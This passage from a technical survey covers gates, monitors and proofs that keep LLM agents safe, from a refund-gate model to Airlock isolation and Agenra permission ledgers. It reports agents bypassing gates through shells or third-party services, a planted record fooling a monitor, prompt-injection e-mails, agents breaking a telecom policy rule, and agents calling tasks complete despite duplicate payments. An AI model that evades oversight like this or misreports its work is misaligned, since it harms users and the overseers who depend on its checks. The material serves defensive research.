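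*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents image generators whose inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce for a stated range of those quantities. Earlier generators used random numbers with no physical meaning, so it was unclear which conditions a proof covered.

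For aircraft taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues measured only how realistic the generated images were. A generator with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen images better than an earlier one with 2.76 million. The taxiing benchmark uses a much smaller network than TaxiNet, which reads images of 8 by 16 pixels.

They verified a different system, a car that must brake for an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing generator of greyscale images, they proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. The best previous verifier had left 3,868 cells undecided. Most of the collisions have little to do with perception, because even immediate full braking would be too late from nearly a third of the starting points. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Using their own generator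 of colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found collisions in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided.

These proofs are about generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects a generator to the camera it replaces.

### What happens on an unfamiliar taxiway

Suppose that engineers have tested TaxiNet only on dry taxiways and it then snows. The consequences depend on the method.

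| Method | What it needs from test data | Errors in successive steps | After the snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor from the weakest assumption | Nothing, but the starting point and dynamics must be right | Any sequence | Still safe if the plane moves as modelled, but may trip more often |
| Table of probabilities | Independent, representative images for every state | Depend only on the current state and condition | The calculated probability is wrong by an unknown amount |
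| Perception contract | Every error that can occur | Any sequence within the contract | The proof no longer applies if an error falls outside the contract |
| Conformal limits | Independent runs with the same controller and conditions | May depend on each other within a run | The stated confidence no longer applies |
| Learned camera model | Images that match the real camera's | Modelled conditions may change at every step | The proof doesn't cover images of snow |

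The monitor relies on the weakest assumption about the network, but it also relies on an assumption about the plane's dynamics, which fails if snow makes the plane slide. The other methods give no warning when the network's errors change. A contract violation, for example, can be detected only by someone who knows the true state. Engineers could add snow to the list of conditions and collect data for it, but only if they think of it first.

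Another option is to rely on different evidence in different conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulation tests and manufacturers' guarantees, and records which evidence supports each conclusion. In its example, a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median result. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow in the air.

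When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera network reports. If the true distance is 30 metres, and the radar gives 29.4 and the laser 30.7, the median must lie between those two readings even if the network reports 80. A proof assistant can check this argument, so the developers can devote all their testing to the remaining conditions, such as rain or a motorcycle ahead. According to Vin and colleagues, this gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The final probability still depends on how often the simulator generates rain and motorcycles, and real roads may have more of both.

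## What a gate or monitor can decide from what it observes

The refund gate, like a taxiing plane that relies on a perception network's estimates, has to act on incomplete information. After a system crash, an order may be marked "claimed" in the database and "refund pending" on the shop's website, but neither status shows whether the money has moved, and verifying the gate's code doesn't show it either.

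### Cases that look alike

An observation map is a function $q$ that gives what a checker sees of a state or run. Two cases $z$ and $z'$ look alike to the checker if $q(z) = q(z')$. Let $f(z)$ be the correct answer to the yes-or-no question that the checker has to settle. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves that a function $h$ with

$$f(z) = h(q(z)) \quad \text{for every } z$$

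exists if and only if $f$ has the same value in any two cases that look alike.

If such an $h$ exists and $q(z) = q(z')$, then $f(z) = h(q(z)) = h(q(z')) = f(z')$. Conversely, if $f$ never differs between cases that look alike, we can define $h$ for each observation as the value that $f$ takes in all the cases behind it. $\blacksquare$

So if two cases look the same to a checker and a property holds in only one of them, the checker can't be right about both. Even when $h$ exists, it may be hard to compute.

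The refund gate's observation map is $q(row, phase, paid) = (row, phase)$. After a crash, the gate therefore can't distinguish (claimed, idle, 0) from (claimed, idle, 1), but calling the payment service again is safe only in the first state. A more capable language model in the gate's place couldn't tell them apart either if it received the same two values. Guessing doesn't help, because a gate that calls again with probability $p$ pays twice with probability $p$ if the refund was already paid, and leaves the customer unpaid with probability $1-p$ if it wasn't.

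### Asking the payment service

A gate or monitor could also observe the payment service's own list of refunds. In the refund model, the service pays immediately when called, so an up-to-date list would answer the question.

Real requests can also be slow. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) points out that a time-out looks the same whether the request never ran, ran but its reply was lost, or is still on its way. An up-to-date list that doesn't show the refund rules out only the second case.

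Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly one refund without a limit on how slow a request can be. Suppose the request times out at $t_0$, and the list shows new payments after a delay of at most $\lambda$. Any policy that always completes the refund within time $T$ of the timeout when the first request never ran must send a second request by $t_0 + T$. Now suppose the first request is slow and takes effect at $t_0 + \delta$, with $\delta > T + \lambda$. Until the policy sends the second request, it observes exactly what it would if the first had never run. It therefore sends the second request, and the customer receives two refunds.

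If the service guarantees that no request takes effect later than $t_0 + \Delta$, the gate can wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ and then read the list. Few services publish such a limit. The usual alternative is an idempotency key, an identifier that the gate sends with the request. The service carries out at most one request with a given key and returns the original result for any repeat. The gate can then safely resend the request with the same key without finding out which case it is in.

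*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores each decision in every case that fits the observation. For the shop, the number of payments would be as follows.

| Response after a time-out | First request never ran | First request still on its way | First request paid, but the list is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
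| Wait | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry counts as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if, in every case consistent with the observation, the first request has not produced a payment and will not produce one later. A key is valid only if the first request included it and the service still has a record of it. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it happens not to cause a duplicate payment.

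Having the gate attach the key is safer than leaving this to the language model. In *RetryBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 tests when the prompt mentioned no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid "candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models reused the correct key every time.

Li ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when a lookup could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. Across models and faults, letting every action carry a key cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and in all the remaining duplicates the agent had omitted or changed the key. The agents' reports were little help, since they described the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

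### One safe response for every case

The key works because a single response is safe in all the cases that look alike. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, make this an exact criterion. Let $C$ be a set of states that the system should never leave. When the language model proposes action $a$ in state $x$, let $S(x,a)$ be the set of responses that the gate can carry out and that keep the system in $C$ whatever happens next. For an observation $y$, let $C_{y,a}$ be the states in $C$ that look like $y$ and in which the model might propose $a$. A gate that decides from $y$ and $a$ alone can keep the system in $C$ if and only if

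$$\bigcap_{x \in C_{y,a}} S(x,a) \neq \varnothing$$

for every $y$ and $a$ that can occur together.

To see why, suppose a gate does keep the system in $C$. It gives the same response in every state of $C_{y,a}$, because these states look alike, so that response belongs to every $S(x,a)$. Conversely, if the intersections are never empty, a designer can pick one response from each. Every step from a state in $C$ then leads to another state in $C$, and by induction the system stays there. $\blacksquare$

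After the refund gate crashes, the customer may be paid or unpaid. Without keys, "call again" is safe only if the customer is unpaid. "Hold" is the only response that is safe in both states, but it never completes the refund. With keys, "call again with the same key" is safe in both states and makes progress.

Checking the states two at a time isn't enough to show that they all share a safe response. If the safe responses in three states are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, each pair of states shares a safe response, but no response is safe in all three.

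In Zhong and Zhu's experiment, models from three families proposed updates for 30 tasks. The gate had to send each update to whichever server, A or B, was in charge at the time, and the update had to take effect exactly once. On a first attempt, the server could return the same acknowledgement whether or not the update had worked. Zhong and Zhu removed one of the gate's resources at a time. The table covers the 428 episodes per version in which the model's proposals fitted the task.

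| What the gate lacked | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Tasks confirmed complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Telemetry showing which server was in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority to use server B | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| A check of whether the update had worked | 0 | 410 | Impossible to confirm |

Without telemetry, holding is the only response that is safe for both servers. Zhong and Zhu programmed the gate to hold in that case, so the zero in the second row follows from the design. The experiment confirms that the theory describes this system correctly, but it doesn't measure how often deployed gates lack such information.

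### Merging histories

A language model's proposals depend on the conversation so far as well as on the current state. A modeler might shrink the model by dropping the history and letting each state allow every proposal that could follow any history. Zhong and Zhu prove that this merged model is sound, since any state with a guarantee in it also has one for some history in the detailed model. But the merged model can lose guarantees that the detailed one has.

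The paper's smallest example has two safe states. To adapt it to the shop, suppose the refund account holds either euros or dollars, and the assistant always proposes a refund in the currency the customer first mentioned. The gate can only carry out the proposal, and a refund in the wrong currency counts as a failure.

| Account | Currency in the conversation | Assistant's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
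| Euro | Euro | Euro refund | Safe |
| Euro | Dollar | Dollar refund | Failure |
| Dollar | Dollar | Dollar refund | Safe |
| Dollar | Euro | Euro refund | Failure |

If the model includes the history, a shop that starts in either safe row stays safe forever. If the model merges the histories, both proposals are possible with either account, and one of them always leads to failure. No starting state then guarantees safety, even though the list of proposals is complete.

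This gate is unusually weak. If it could see the account and refuse a proposal, it would be safe in the merged model too. A gate with more options loses its guarantee only if merged histories with the same state and proposal have no safe response in common.

The example also assumes a link between the history and what the assistant proposes. The arbitrary-output model has no such link, because the assistant may propose anything after any history. History can still matter in other ways, for instance if it determines which responses are available.

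However, Zhong and Zhu also prove that a proposal can give the gate information about the hidden state, and that this can restore a common safe response. In the currency example, a proposed euro refund reveals that the customer mentioned euros. To rely on this information, a designer must trust the assistant to behave as assumed, which most of the proofs about gates are meant to avoid.

### The gate, the agent and the later assessor

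Different checkers see different parts of the same run. Huang distinguishes three views.

| View | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Execution gate | The agent's text so far and the tool call it proposes, before the call runs |
| Agent | The text it has produced and received so far, and its next message or tool call |
| Later assessor | The log of the finished run, sometimes with task data that the agent never received |

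Huang's main example comes from customer service at a telephone company. The policy forbids an agent to restore a suspended line whose contract has ended. Let $e(\ell)$ mean that a record returned to the agent shows an ended contract for line $\ell$. The recorded form of the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\; \big(e(\ell) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathit{Exec}(\mathit{resume}(\ell))\big),$$

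where $\mathbf{G}$ means "from now on" and $\mathit{Exec}$ means that the software executes the call. The formula refers to the future, which a gate can't see. On a finished run, however, it is equivalent to

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\; \big(\mathit{Exec}(\mathit{resume}(\ell)) \Rightarrow \neg \mathbf{O}\,e(\ell)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{O}$ means "at some point so far". A gate can enforce this version by keeping the records and refusing to restore any line that they show as ended.

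The actual form of the rule replaces $e(\ell)$ with $e^\star(\ell)$, which means the contract really has ended. If the database is out of date, two runs can contain identical records even though the contract has ended in only one of them. By the basic limit, neither the gate, the agent, nor the assessor can then decide whether the agent broke the actual rule. The two forms agree only if the records are available and current.

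### Forbidding an action and making one happen

Some rules require an action, such as running a diagnostic after every repair. A gate can't enforce such a rule, because refusing calls doesn't make the agent run the diagnostic. The gate could refuse all other calls until the agent complies, but the agent might stop making calls altogether.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured the mistakes that remain when a gate checks an agent's steps. Their agents carried out the steps of a project as a user asked for them, and the gate refused any step that was blocked, cancelled or already done. With the model Qwen3-235B and ten-step projects, the share of episodes without a mistake rose from 38% to 98% with the gate. Most of the remaining mistakes were omissions. Of 68 omissions in a larger set of episodes, the gate caused 35 by wrongly treating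 a step as blocked. In another 17 the agent declined a step it was allowed to take, and in 16 it gave the wrong code or order number.

The gate also depends on an accurate record of the project. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into that record, success fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per episode, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. If the record wrongly marks a step as done, the gate blocks that step and the agent can't complete the project correctly.

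### Checking 456 customer-service runs

Huang applied several kinds of checker to 456 published runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench. In these runs, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent attempted 114 tasks four times each, with another model playing the customer. Huang added the checkers one at a time and counted the runs that at least one had flagged.

| Checker added | What it detects | Runs flagged so far |
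|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | A wrong outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Violations of 19 rules taken from the company's policy | 391 |
| Support checker | Certain claims and purchases that the agent's own readings don't support | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns typical of runs that the benchmark scored as failures | 407 |
| Gate for the contract rule | Attempts to restore a line after a record of an ended contract | 407 |

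In one run, the agent read that a contract had ended in January 2025, restored the line anyway and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark required only the transfer, so it gave the run full marks. The rule against restoring a line after its contract has ended applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30 of them, and the benchmark rewarded 22 of those.

In another run, the agent broke no rule on the list. It read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for \$2. The policy required the agent to check data usage before such a sale, and the agent had done so. Only the support checker flagged the purchase as a mistake. The benchmark also failed the run, but because the original fault remained.

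The early-warning monitor caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, but none of the 30 contract violations. Huang trained it on the benchmark's scores, so it learned to detect the same failures. Its agreement with the benchmark is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

The gate flagged no new runs, but it is the only checker in the table that can prevent a violation. In a replay of the logs, it refused all 30 forbidden restorations. If every restoration call on a system goes through the gate, the recorded rule holds in every run. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

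That leaves 49 runs that no checker flagged. Each checker tests for only one kind of failure, so a run with no flags may still have violated the policy. Huang's count leaves out a twentieth rule, which forbids combining prose and a tool call in one message, because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs. At least 45 of the 49 unflagged runs must therefore have broken it. That rule only concerns formatting, but the list may also lack more serious rules that nobody has written down.

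A rule with no violations in 456 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to about 2.6%, at 95% confidence. Huang treats the 114 tasks as the independent units because the four attempts at each task resemble each other, so the upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/114}$.

### What the log leaves out

An assessor can only judge what the log contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested a monitor on recorded runs from three collections, including AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in an agent's data. The monitor's rules required approval before risky actions, such as payments and deletions. For GPT-4o, it flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

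The false alarms came from gaps in the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn, so the rule flagged every risky action. None of the three collections recorded times, so a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could not be tested on them. The paper proposes that logs record twelve fields for each event, including the time, any approval, and the state before and after.

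A gate or monitor that observes more of the history can distinguish runs that otherwise look alike. In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The recipient appears in the past transactions in the harmless run, but in the attack the account number appears only in an e-mail. A rule that flagged only payments to unknown recipients reduced false alarms in banking from 44% to 24%, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

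But an attacker can write into the history too. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor allowed 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, and the planted line no longer worked.

A log can also be missing whole events. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a validator that checks signed logs of agent actions, and they list log completeness among its assumptions. For every lasting effect $m$ within the system's boundary, the log must contain an event $e$ that describes it, with

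$$\mathrm{Seal}(e) < \mathrm{Commit}(m).$$

The recorder must sign and store the event before the effect takes place. In tests, the validator rejected every altered log and every log containing an action the gate had not permitted. Those actions still left events to examine, but if a payment leaves no event, the remaining log can still be valid.

Rhodes and Kang show how a designer can justify the assumption that every effect has a recorded event. Only one component may hold the credentials needed to cause effects, it must wait for the recorder's signed confirmation before each one, and the recorder's signing key must be safe. Whether only that component holds the credentials depends on the deployment.

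The guarantee doesn't ensure that every logged event happened. If the server crashes after the recorder has stored the event but before the payment, the log describes a payment that was never made. A log that is complete in this sense contains every refund, but the refund gate still can't determine from it whether a claimed order was paid. Entries can also omit consequences. For example, a purchase record may not show what the buyer can do with the purchase.

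### Between the check and the action

Huang's guarantee for the gate also requires that the state the gate checked is still current when the call runs. Security engineers call a violation of this requirement a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Khan's travel agent had this kind of flaw and booked a date that the user had since changed.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the correct solution reads something that could change before a later call relies on it. They combined such pairs of calls into single tools, which shortened the average gap between the read and the later call from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. A shorter gap makes an attack harder, but it doesn't make a system easier to verify if the proof allows other programs to act during the gap.

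Two correct checks can together allow a rule to be broken. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two requests draw on a team's budget at the same time. Each check reads that the team has spent 9 credits and approves its request. Both payments then go through, bringing the total to 11 and exceeding the budget. Unlike the two agents in Sterling's example, both checks have access to the total, but it is out of date by the time the second payment happens. Human approval can become outdated in the same way if other payments go through while the reviewer is deciding.

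The remedy is to make the check and the change a single operation. In *AstronOS* (2026), each check records the version of the state it examined, and the system accepts the result only if that version is still current. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) likewise recommends repeating the permission check inside the database lock or conditional request that performs the write. The repaired refund gate claims orders this way.

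A version check can block an action based on an outdated policy, but it can't determine the correct action. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tests agents whose permissions change while they work. Agents that relied on a stored copy of the policy took a forbidden action in 50% of evaluations. When agents reread the policy and a gate also checked its version, they took no forbidden actions in 240 evaluations but carried out the required action in only 83 of 120.

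Checking the version inside the shop's database also doesn't cover anything outside it. AstronOS's guarantee applies to the system's own state and excludes external actions by tools. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a case where a remote authority has withdrawn a permission while the gate still holds the old version. The gate's pass and its database match, but the current policy would not allow the action. This could happen in the shop if the owner withdraws the assistant's right to issue refunds just after the gate has claimed an order. To prevent that refund, the payment service would have to check the permission itself when it pays, or the owner would have to guarantee that permissions stay valid for a fixed time.

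## Assumptions about who can act, and with what permissions

The refund gate can prevent a double payment only if every payment goes through it. This requirement, called complete mediation, has been a standard principle of computer security since Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it in 1975. Proofs about gates assume complete mediation, which the gate's code can't guarantee.

If the shop's accounting program also holds the key to the payment account and sometimes issues refunds itself, the refund model needs one more step. This step can happen at any time and adds 1 to *paid* without changing the gate's data.

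| Step | *row* | *phase* | *paid* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | open | idle | 0 |
| The accounting program refunds the order | open | idle | 1 |
| The assistant requests a refund and the gate claims the order | claimed | about to call | 1 |
| The gate calls the payment service, which pays | claimed | pending | 2 |

The gate follows its verified program throughout this run, but the accounting program breaks the proof's invariant that an open row means an unpaid order. The theorem becomes true again if *paid* counts only the gate's own payments. It is then worthless to the owner, who wanted to know that the shop never pays twice, because the accounting program could still refund the same order twice by itself.

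### Ways around a gate

An agent can bypass a gate without a second key, for instance by using a general shell. More generally, *Metis* (2026) points out that an agent can often produce the same effect with several tools that are subject to different checks. A gate should therefore report which of these paths it covers.

The assistant can also bypass a gate through a service that has its own permissions. For example, if the shop's delivery company automatically refunds a customer when someone marks a parcel as lost, the assistant can cause a refund by changing the parcel's status. A gate that checks only the payment tool never receives a request.

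In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A payment tool can become one if the agent framework checks only whether the agent may call the tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) demonstrates this with a real framework and a simulated payment backend. The framework carried out an unauthorised payout, but refused the identical call after the researchers added a guard that compares each call's arguments with a separate policy. The guard also rejects the floating-point value "not a number" as an amount. A simple rule such as "refuse if the amount exceeds the limit" would let it through, because that comparison is always false for this value.

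The gate's rules also need protection. According to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), anyone who can answer a coding agent's permission prompts may implicitly gain the right to change its policy. If another program answers on the user's behalf, a reply such as "always allow" could switch off a check for all later calls.

### A guarantee for any agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) identifies the conditions an agent's environment must meet for a safety guarantee to cover every possible agent. In its framework, two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock. The agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call respects the contract. The Airlock runs the call only if a small proof checker accepts the proof.

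In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000 and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. After receiving a planted e-mail with a request to send the passport to another address, the agent tries to do so. The Airlock blocks the attempt because the required statement is false and has no proof.

To state what the agent must prove, let $C$ be the condition set by the contract, and let $D(i,s,s')$ mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input $i$ that starts in state $s$ can pass through state $s'$. For every state $s$ that satisfies $C$ and fits what the agent can see, the agent has to prove

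$$\exists s'\; D(i,s,s') \;\;\wedge\;\; \forall s'\; \big(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big).$$

The second part rules out a breach at any moment during the call. The first part rules out calls that the model doesn't describe, because the second part would be vacuously true of them. The full rule also accounts for changes that occur while the Airlock is checking the proof.

The model $D$ has to include everything that can happen during the call. If the agent can also act outside the Airlock, this includes anything the agent might do there during the call. Engineers could model one particular agent, but they would then need a new model for each new agent. They could instead include every change that any agent could make, but if a breach is then possible during every call, the Airlock can never approve a call.

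Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this choice by isolating the agent, which requires three conditions:

- The agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock runs.
- A running tool receives nothing from the agent except its input, which is fixed when the call begins.
- What happens during the call depends on the world, the tool and the input, and not on what the agent is computing.

Let $E^{\alpha}(i,s,s')$ mean that a real call can reach $s'$ while agent $\alpha$ is running, and let $E^{\bullet}(i,s,s')$ mean that it can do so with none of the agent's processes running. Under isolation,

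$$E^{\alpha}(i,s,s') \Rightarrow E^{\bullet}(i,s,s') \quad \text{for every agent } \alpha.$$

This holds because the agent can't influence the call once it has begun, so the same sequence of events could occur without the agent. Engineers can therefore check $D$ once, with no agent present, and rely on it for all agents.

The resulting theorem guarantees the protection the parties want from the start of the contract until it closes, whichever agent is running. Besides isolation, it assumes that the proof checker is sound, the tool models are complete, and the Airlock works as specified and keeps the contract between calls. It also assumes that the recorded state describes the world correctly and that the contract's condition is strong enough to give that protection.

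Isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the models include everything the agent could do with it and none of those actions breaks the contract. For example, the shop's assistant could safely have read-only access to the list of past refunds.

### Protecting the payment account from others

Isolating the assistant doesn't stop the accounting program, an employee or the delivery company from paying a second time. Ciliberto and colleagues protect a resource from everyone by applying complete mediation to the resource itself, an approach they call custody.

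For a payment account, a single routine issues all payment instructions and enters each one in a register before sending it. If $J$ is the set of instructions actually sent and $s$ is the register, the property to maintain is

$$J \subseteq s.$$

This holds if only the routine can add to the register, nobody can remove or change an entry, and no one else can send or alter an instruction. Each new instruction is then in the register before it joins $J$, and it stays in the register. Whether anyone else can send or alter an instruction depends on who holds the account's credentials and on whether the payment provider rejects instructions that lack them.

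To get this protection, the shop's owner could give a new key only to the gate and cancel all the others, including employees' logins. Employees and the accounting program would then request refunds through the gate. The owner could instead ask the payment provider to reject any second refund on an order, no matter who requests it. Either way, the shop has to trust the provider to carry out each instruction as written.

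### Permissions that run out

Even when every action passes through the gate, the guarantee depends on the permissions the gate enforces. Some permissions can be used only a limited number of times, such as permission to refund an order once. A monitor then has to record how often the agent has used each permission, and overlapping permissions can interact in surprising ways.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions and a monitor that enforces it. In the main example, an agent may delete A once and B once, and the policy lists the permission for B first. For each request, the monitor deducts one use from the first matching permission in the list that has any left. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either A or B.

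| Requests | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then B | Both allowed | B refused, because A used up the first permission |
| A, then A | Second request refused | Both allowed, one under each permission |

Although the revision only expands what a permission covers, it blocks a legitimate sequence and allows the agent to delete A twice. A developer could easily miss this because the new policy allows either deletion as a first request, and a test that deletes B before A still succeeds.

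A more sophisticated monitor could save the first permission for B by counting A against the second. But no monitor can always choose correctly without knowing what the agent will request later. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each allows one use. If the agent requests A first, counting it against the first permission blocks a later request for B, and counting it against the second blocks a later request for C. Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved this limit in 2006 while studying licences for digital media. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore keep the simple first-match rule and check each revision before it takes effect.

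### Comparing the old and new ledgers

Their check asks whether every sequence of requests allowed by the old policy is still allowed by the new one. It uses a simulation relation, this time between the two ledgers. Let $u$ be the counts of used permissions under the old policy and $v$ the counts under the new one. The relation $R$ must contain the starting pair, in which all counts are zero. Whenever $(u,v) \in R$ and the old policy allows a request $e$ that changes $u$ to $u'$, the new policy must also allow $e$ and change $v$ to some $v'$ with

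$$(u',v') \in R.$$

By induction, the new policy then allows every sequence the old one did, provided that outside services return the same results under both policies.

No such relation exists for the widened policy. Both ledgers start at (0, 0). Deleting A changes the old ledger to (0, 1) and the new one to (1, 0), so $R$ would have to contain this pair. But after this deletion, the old policy allows B and the new one forbids it.

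Raising a limit without changing anything else always passes the check. Here $R$ holds when each permission has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old. Suppose the old policy charges permission $j$. The new policy then charges either $j$ or an earlier permission $k$. If it charges $j$, both ledgers lose one use of $j$ and $R$ still holds. If it charges $k$, the old policy must have had no uses of $k$ left, or it would have charged $k$ too. After the charge, the new policy has at least zero uses of $k$ left, so it still has at least as many as the old policy, and only the old policy has lost a use of $j$, so $R$ still holds.

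The comparison runs in the opposite direction from the refund gate's refinement proof, which showed that the software does no more than its model allows. The new policy has to match every step of the old one, so it allows at least as much and possibly more. For example, adding a second deletion of A at the end of the original list preserves every old sequence but also allows A to be deleted twice, so safety has to be checked separately.

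Agenra's monitor has a core written in Lean, which checks each request and updates the ledger before a tool runs. The proofs are about functions that this core actually executes. A Python layer translates the policies, passes requests to the core and runs the tools. Nobody has proved this layer correct, so it belongs to the trusted base. The theorems give no protection if this layer runs a different operation from the one the core approved. They also assume that the system handles one request at a time. A failed request still uses up its permission, just as the refund gate keeps an order claimed after a crash.

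Shivakumar and colleagues tested the check on 51 policy revisions they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that lost one. General rules, such as the one for raised limits, were enough for 16 of the 21. For the other five, Python code generated a specific relation and Lean verified it. Two of the approved revisions still allowed forbidden actions, so the check doesn't establish safety. Almost half of the revisions were reorderings of a single list of four permissions, so the results are weak evidence of how often the check would approve harmless changes in real software.

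Another test used one change from a real application, the open-source app builder Dyad, which had raised its limit on free messages from five to ten. The change passed the check. However, Agenra's model matches Dyad imperfectly, because Dyad gives back a use when a message fails and resets the count after a time, and the model does neither.

### A report for Alice

A longer example combines limits on use with rules about where data comes from. An agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, at most once. An attacker may plant text with instructions to send the whole report, use a different address or send it again.

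The agent reads the report, runs a tool called Sanitize that selects the approved fields, looks up Alice's address in a directory and sends the message. The first version of the policy required the message to be public and the address to come from that directory, and it let the agent send at most one message. It still allowed the agent to send Alice public text unrelated to the report, so Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the message must come from Sanitize.

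The agent can still send Alice a decoy by running Sanitize on text written by the attacker. This uses up the only permission to release the report and the only permission to send a message, so Alice never gets the real report. Adding a rule that Sanitize's input must come from the tool that reads the report blocks the decoy and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. The monitor enforced every version of the policy correctly, but it could not detect that a rule was missing.

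Changing the limits shows again why it isn't enough to check that a change preserves old sequences. Raising the limit on address lookups from one to two passes this check and lets the agent look up Alice's address a second time. Raising the limit on sends from one to two also passes, but it lets the agent send a second message if a reviewer approves it.

Agenra can search for such failures in all workflows up to a chosen number of events. With four or five events the agent can't complete a delivery, so Agenra reports the result as vacuous instead of safe. Searching up to six events took 0.8 seconds and up to eight took 154, which limits the method to short workflows. When the send limit was two, the search found the repeated message.

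The evaluation also included attacks against agents based on two language models, using the first version of the policy. Without a guard, one agent sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacks and the other in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both numbers to zero, but so did a simpler guard written by hand for this task. The attacks still disrupted the work, and the agents completed only 5 and 10 of the 20 tasks, with or without a guard.

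### Credentials that arrive during a task

Agenra's permission lists stay fixed during a task, but an agent that can buy services or create accounts may gain powers that nobody listed in advance. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that allows an agent to spend \$20 on one isolated cloud computer with read-only access. The price is correct, the payment goes through and the provider confirms delivery, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

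The transaction record would look the same if the provider had delivered the restricted computer, so checking that record alone can't distinguish an acceptable purchase from a dangerous one. A spending limit doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent allowed only one active worker could register four free ones under different names. It could also return a purchase for a refund while the credential continues to work.

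Zhu and Wang therefore treat the purchase and the use of what it returns as separate decisions. Three steps follow delivery.

1. **Quarantine.** A program called a broker stores whatever the provider returns in a vault that the agent can't open.
2. **Resolution.** The broker reads the resource's actual settings from the provider and works out what the resource can do. If a setting is unknown, the broker assumes an upper limit on the power it could give. If no reliable limit exists, the resource stays in quarantine.
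3. **Activation.** The broker checks what the agent would have if it received the new resource in addition to everything already active. If the combination is within the task's limits, the agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, and never the credential itself.

The broker has to check the combination of resources an agent would hold, because resources that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A policy might let an agent hold a credential for reading private data or one for publishing on the web, but not both. For the same reason, the broker treats a refunded resource as still held until the provider confirms that it no longer works. The broker repeats this check each time the agent uses a resource, since the policy or the resource may have changed.

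Some cloud providers already make part of this distinction. Amazon Web Services, for example, has separate permissions for starting a computer and for attaching a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang want a common rule for credentials, accounts, services and other agents.

They prove that active resources stay within the task's limits under eleven assumptions. These include:

- Every purchase, returned resource and protected action passes through the broker.
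- The provider's information is authentic, and the broker interprets it without underestimating what the resource can do.
- The broker can recognise different account names that belong to the same owner.
- The final check and the protected action form a single operation, so nothing can change between them.

The first assumption fails if the provider sends a credential straight to the agent. Zhu and Wang exclude general shells and direct network access from their claim of complete mediation.

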